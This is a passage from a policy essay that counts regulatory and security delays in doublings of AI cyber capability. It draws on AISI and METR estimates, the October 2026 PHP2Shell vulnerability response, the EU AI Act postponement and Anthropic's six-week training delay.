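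Over a year, the horizon grows 2.8-fold if it doubles every eight months and 5.9-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months. A bank that planned its defences from the November estimate of eight months would have prepared for less than half the growth, even if it had done the arithmetic correctly. Whitty made the same kind of error when he calculated how soon London's intensive-care beds would fill.

On METR's broader set of tasks, the horizon has recently doubled about every four months. This is close to AISI's rate, but the two are not independent, since both organisations test the same companies' models in much the same way. AISI also describes its cyber tasks as narrow. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models complete 50% of apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from just over 10% in early 2024, so the ratio of tasks solved to tasks failed rose about ninefold.

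AISI publishes the growth as a doubling time, the form Schonger and Sele's students understood best, and the message seems to have reached at least some of its audience. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes an adviser at the security company Huntress, who put the doubling time at four months and called the government's warning to businesses "an alarm bell".

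### How long defenders have

The most capable models are closed, so their developers control access and can block some misuse. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. Once defenders first see a new ability in a closed model, they have roughly as long as open-weight models take to catch up before they must expect it from any attacker.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two estimates overlap and come from different tests, so they don't show whether the lag changed between July and October. For general capability, Epoch AI found that the lag has averaged four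 months since January 2026.

If the cyber horizon doubles every 4.7 months, open-weight models that lag closed ones by six to seven months are about 1.4 doublings behind, so the best open-weight model can complete tasks roughly 40% as long as the best closed one can. Faster growth would widen that gap in task length without giving defenders any more time, and they would still need months to find and repair flaws.

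Defenders may have even less than six months, because attackers can also use closed models, and some attacks don't require the best model. In a report of 29 October, Epoch AI found that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. That leaves a browser developer only the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users.

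Security agencies had recognised the problem by the summer. AISI warned that the shorter lag left defenders less time to prepare, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, issued a joint call to action. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* interprets the call as an admission that nobody can now restrict these abilities to well-intentioned users.

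### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is the programming language behind about 70% of websites. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that a developer noticed the first signs of one of the two flaws in 2024 while repairing something else. At the time, nobody could find a practical way to exploit it. Every proposed fix risked breaking other software or creating new problems, and the small security team, which decided by consensus, worked on it on and off for months. The Foundation calls this delay "a structural failure".

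In the summer of 2026, researchers using AI found a way for an attacker to take control of a server without logging in. The security firm Calif began an audit on 30 July as part of an OpenAI programme and reported the problem on 11 August. OpenAI reported the same underlying flaw that day, and the security company Wiz sent its own report on 24 August. The Foundation made the repair its top priority and coordinated with the largest web hosts so that they could protect their customers before the details became public.

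The secret lasted until 20 October, two days before the planned release, when the flaws' reference numbers began circulating online. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that Calif then published a demonstration video by mistake, and that copies spread after it deleted the original. The Foundation brought the release forward by a day but could not publish at once because it was still packaging the fix. Early on 21 October Chainguard, a software distributor, released the fix before everyone else, which gave attackers a chance to study it (Greig, 2026).

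Many operators took their websites offline before the fix was released, including several governments and companies such as Nintendo, according to *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* (Greig, 2026). The Netherlands shut its government portal and DigiD, the login system for public services, and Finland closed all its public-facing online government services, according to a Japanese report, *PHP脆弱性、海外では“政府サイトごと停止”も* (林, 2026). The Wikimedia Foundation switched off some systems as a precaution, which made parts of Wikipedia unavailable to some users. Agencies in Britain, the EU and the United States advised anyone who couldn't install the fix immediately to consider taking their systems offline, according to a Taiwanese report, *PHP2Shell漏洞衝擊* (Alion, 2026).

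The internet company Cloudflare had already begun filtering malicious traffic at 3:02 a.m. UTC that day, according to *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (Krebs, 2026). Its chief executive later said that Cloudflare saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes, hundreds of thousands within two hours and millions by the following day, as quoted in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026).

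Attempts rose along what looks like an epidemic curve because the announcement told many attackers about the flaws at the same moment, not because one attempt caused the next. If attempts had kept growing tenfold every 75 minutes, as they did early on, there would have been about ten trillion within another ten hours. The count also includes attempts that failed, and on 22 October officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had not seen a single one succeed.

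Successful attacks came later and were few:

- **23 to 24 October:** A suspected Chinese group broke into most of the 24 firewalls, devices that guard a network, that the security company Dream later found compromised. Two appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, reports that the attackers had a target list of 240.
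- **24 to 26 October:** A researcher confirmed 35 successful attacks on decoy servers, which he had deliberately set up in a way that favoured the attacker. The US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed exploitation on 26 October and gave federal agencies until that Thursday to install the fix, according to Alspach (2026), in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*.
- **29 October:** The security company GreyNoise had counted at least six successes.

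Palo Alto Networks initially linked a breach at a European government agency to the flaws, but withdrew the claim because it could not confirm the connection.

### Foresight, luck or overreaction

The operators who closed their sites took growth into account. They had seen little or no damage, but they acted on what might happen within hours. Even so, they acted only after the first attacks had begun. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the earliest attempts to 17 October, four days before the fix.

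They also faced an easier decision than ministers did in March 2020. Experts had already identified the flaw and demonstrated the danger, so nobody had to extrapolate a curve. A fix was due within a day, and operators could reopen their sites as soon as they installed it. Closing a government website for a day also risks far less than closing schools for a month, so it can be worthwhile even if an attack is unlikely. The case is good evidence that people will act early on a specific warning when doing so causes little disruption, but weaker evidence that they will respond to a trend.

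In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asks whether the profession overreacted. Some experts had expected attackers to move faster than they did. The vice-president of Germany's cyber agency said the flaws were harder to exploit than his agency had assumed when planning for the release. In *PHP had a rough week for security*, the journalist Zack Whittaker (2026) admits he expected a wave of mass hacking. He attributes its absence to the advance work with web hosts and to the luck that the flaws were difficult to use.

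The difficulty of the attack explains much of the calm. Nobody had protected the decoy servers, yet attackers succeeded mainly on those with a favourable set-up. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that by the morning of 26 October one laboratory's monitoring had recorded more than 50,000 malicious requests from over 600 addresses, but there was still no sign of reliable attacks on servers in general. The calm may not last, because the security firm Trail of Bits has an unpublished attack that its chief executive says works against standard configurations.

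The response in October also followed long inaction. In 2024, the PHP team had judged the flaw partly by what attackers could do with it at the time. At AISI's later estimate of 4.7 months per doubling, models' cyber horizon grew about 19-fold from December 2024 to August 2026. Judging the flaw that way is close to exponential growth neglect, although few people could have known the rate in 2024. The team's shortage of staff and difficulty choosing a fix would also have caused delay anyway.

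AI has since increased the team's workload. The team has published 15 confirmed flaws since July and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce. AI helps sort the reports, but a person makes every decision. Germany's contact tracers had a similar problem in autumn 2020, when cases doubled but the number of tracers did not.

Smaller operators are even slower to install fixes. A consultant told Alspach that large organisations install them immediately, while small and medium-sized businesses without a security budget would suffer most. Researchers at Cisco estimated that about half of vulnerable PHP systems may never receive a fix, and the PHP project no longer supports versions older than 8.2. The project itself also responded more slowly than it had in October. Another flaw became public two days after the emergency release, and Arghire (2026),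 in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*, reports that the fix was still on its way on 19 November.

### Counting delay in doublings

Laws take longer than software fixes. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he has a stake in how governments regulate AI, but a recent European decision fits his comparison.

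The EU's AI Act was due to impose its first duties on high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, on 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. Dividing a delay by the doubling time gives the number of doublings that occur during it, which can be compared with the number in a week of March 2020.

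| Delay | Doubling time | Doublings | Growth during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week in March 2020 | 3 days (infections) | 2.3 | 5-fold |
| PHP, 71 days from Calif's report to the fix | 4.7 months (AISI, cyber tasks) | 0.5 | 1.4-fold |
| EU, 16 months | 7 months (METR's original rate) | 2.3 | 4.9-fold |
| EU, 16 months | 4.7 months (AISI, cyber tasks) | 3.4 | 11-fold |
| EU, 16 months | 4 months (METR's recent rate) | 4 | 16-fold |

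At the original rate, METR's measure of AI capability would double as many times during the postponement as the epidemic did in one week of the first wave. At the recent rate, it would double four times, as the epidemic did in 12 days in March 2020.

The comparison measures how much the technology changes while legislators wait, but the harm caused by waiting need not double when the time horizon does. The PHP flaws caused little known damage even though AI had become much better at finding such flaws, and the same models help defenders too. But harm could also jump suddenly, for example when an open-weight model first becomes able to carry out a particular attack reliably.

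The postponed duties also have little to do with hacking. They cover uses such as recruitment, credit and education, where a model's ability to work on long tasks may have little effect on the risk. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025.

When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were late, and that some member states had not yet appointed authorities to enforce the rules. Companies would have had to meet requirements without knowing how regulators would judge them. These are fair reasons to postpone, and they don't suggest that anyone miscalculated exponential growth. But they concern only the readiness of the rules, and don't show whether officials considered how much AI would change by December 2027.

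### Why six weeks may become three days

A developer can also slow the growth itself. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend). Smaller-scale research would continue.

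At a four-month doubling time, six weeks is about a third of a doubling. But the AI Futures Project calculated in December that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or 5% to 7% of the delay (*Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*).

Either competition or continued research could produce such a small effect. Suppose Anthropic would reach some dangerous capability on day 100 and a rival would reach it on day 103. If Anthropic waits 42 days, the capability still arrives on day 103, only three days later. Separately, if research continues at 95% of its usual speed during the wait, Anthropic loses only about two days of progress, and the postponed model benefits from whatever the company's researchers learn in the meantime.

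A country that locked down a week earlier in March 2020 got most of the benefit itself, because its infections depended mainly on contacts within its borders. An AI company can't protect the world from a capability that its competitors are about to develop. A pause by all the leading developers, covering research as well as training, would delay the capability by much closer to six weeks, but they would all have to agree to it, and Merkel struggled to get that kind of agreement from 16 state premiers.

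The estimate that the delay would postpone the capability by three days also leaves out the benefit of what Anthropic does in the meantime. If it uses the six weeks to stop someone from stealing its model, it could preserve the months of warning that defenders get before attackers have an equally capable model.

### Thresholds agreed in advance

One remedy for late reactions is to decide beforehand what evidence will trigger which action, so that officials don't have to recognise the danger and argue about the response at the same time. The PHP team did this on a small scale on 20 October, when it announced a release time and reserved the right to publish earlier if details leaked or attacks began (Redmond, 2026, *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*). But a trigger can't make a response faster than the preparations allow, and the fix was still being packaged when the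 details leaked.

A threshold for a growing threat has to allow for that lead time. If a response takes L months to prepare and the ability doubles every d months, the trigger should be the dangerous level divided by 2^(L/d). Suppose a government considers a model dangerous once it can complete 160-hour cyber tasks, and needs 12 months to put safeguards in place:

1. With a doubling time of eight months, it should act when models reach 57 hours.
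2. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, it should act at 27 hours.
3. If it chooses 57 hours and the true doubling time is 4.7 months, models reach 160 hours after about seven months, and the safeguards arrive five months late.

A government that had relied on AISI's November 2025 estimate could have made this mistake. It would also need to test closed models, because if it waited until an open-weight model crossed the threshold, anyone could already have downloaded a copy.

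Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated research that can apply before the acceleration is visible. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, the company said it had met this threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed. A threshold based on expectations suits something that grows quickly, but Anthropic decides for itself when it has been met. METR had concluded that Anthropic's August risk report understated how much the company's research was speeding up, so an outside judge might have recognised sooner that the threshold had been met.

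The other objection is that people can change a threshold when it becomes inconvenient. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The EU wrote its August 2026 deadline into law, then moved it with an amendment that took effect six days before the deadline. Some changes are reasonable, since a rule written two years earlier may rest on a wrong estimate. An independent evaluator could make abuse harder by measuring the trigger and publishing the result. A legislature could also require anyone who relaxes a threshold to state the current doubling time and how many doublings the change would add.
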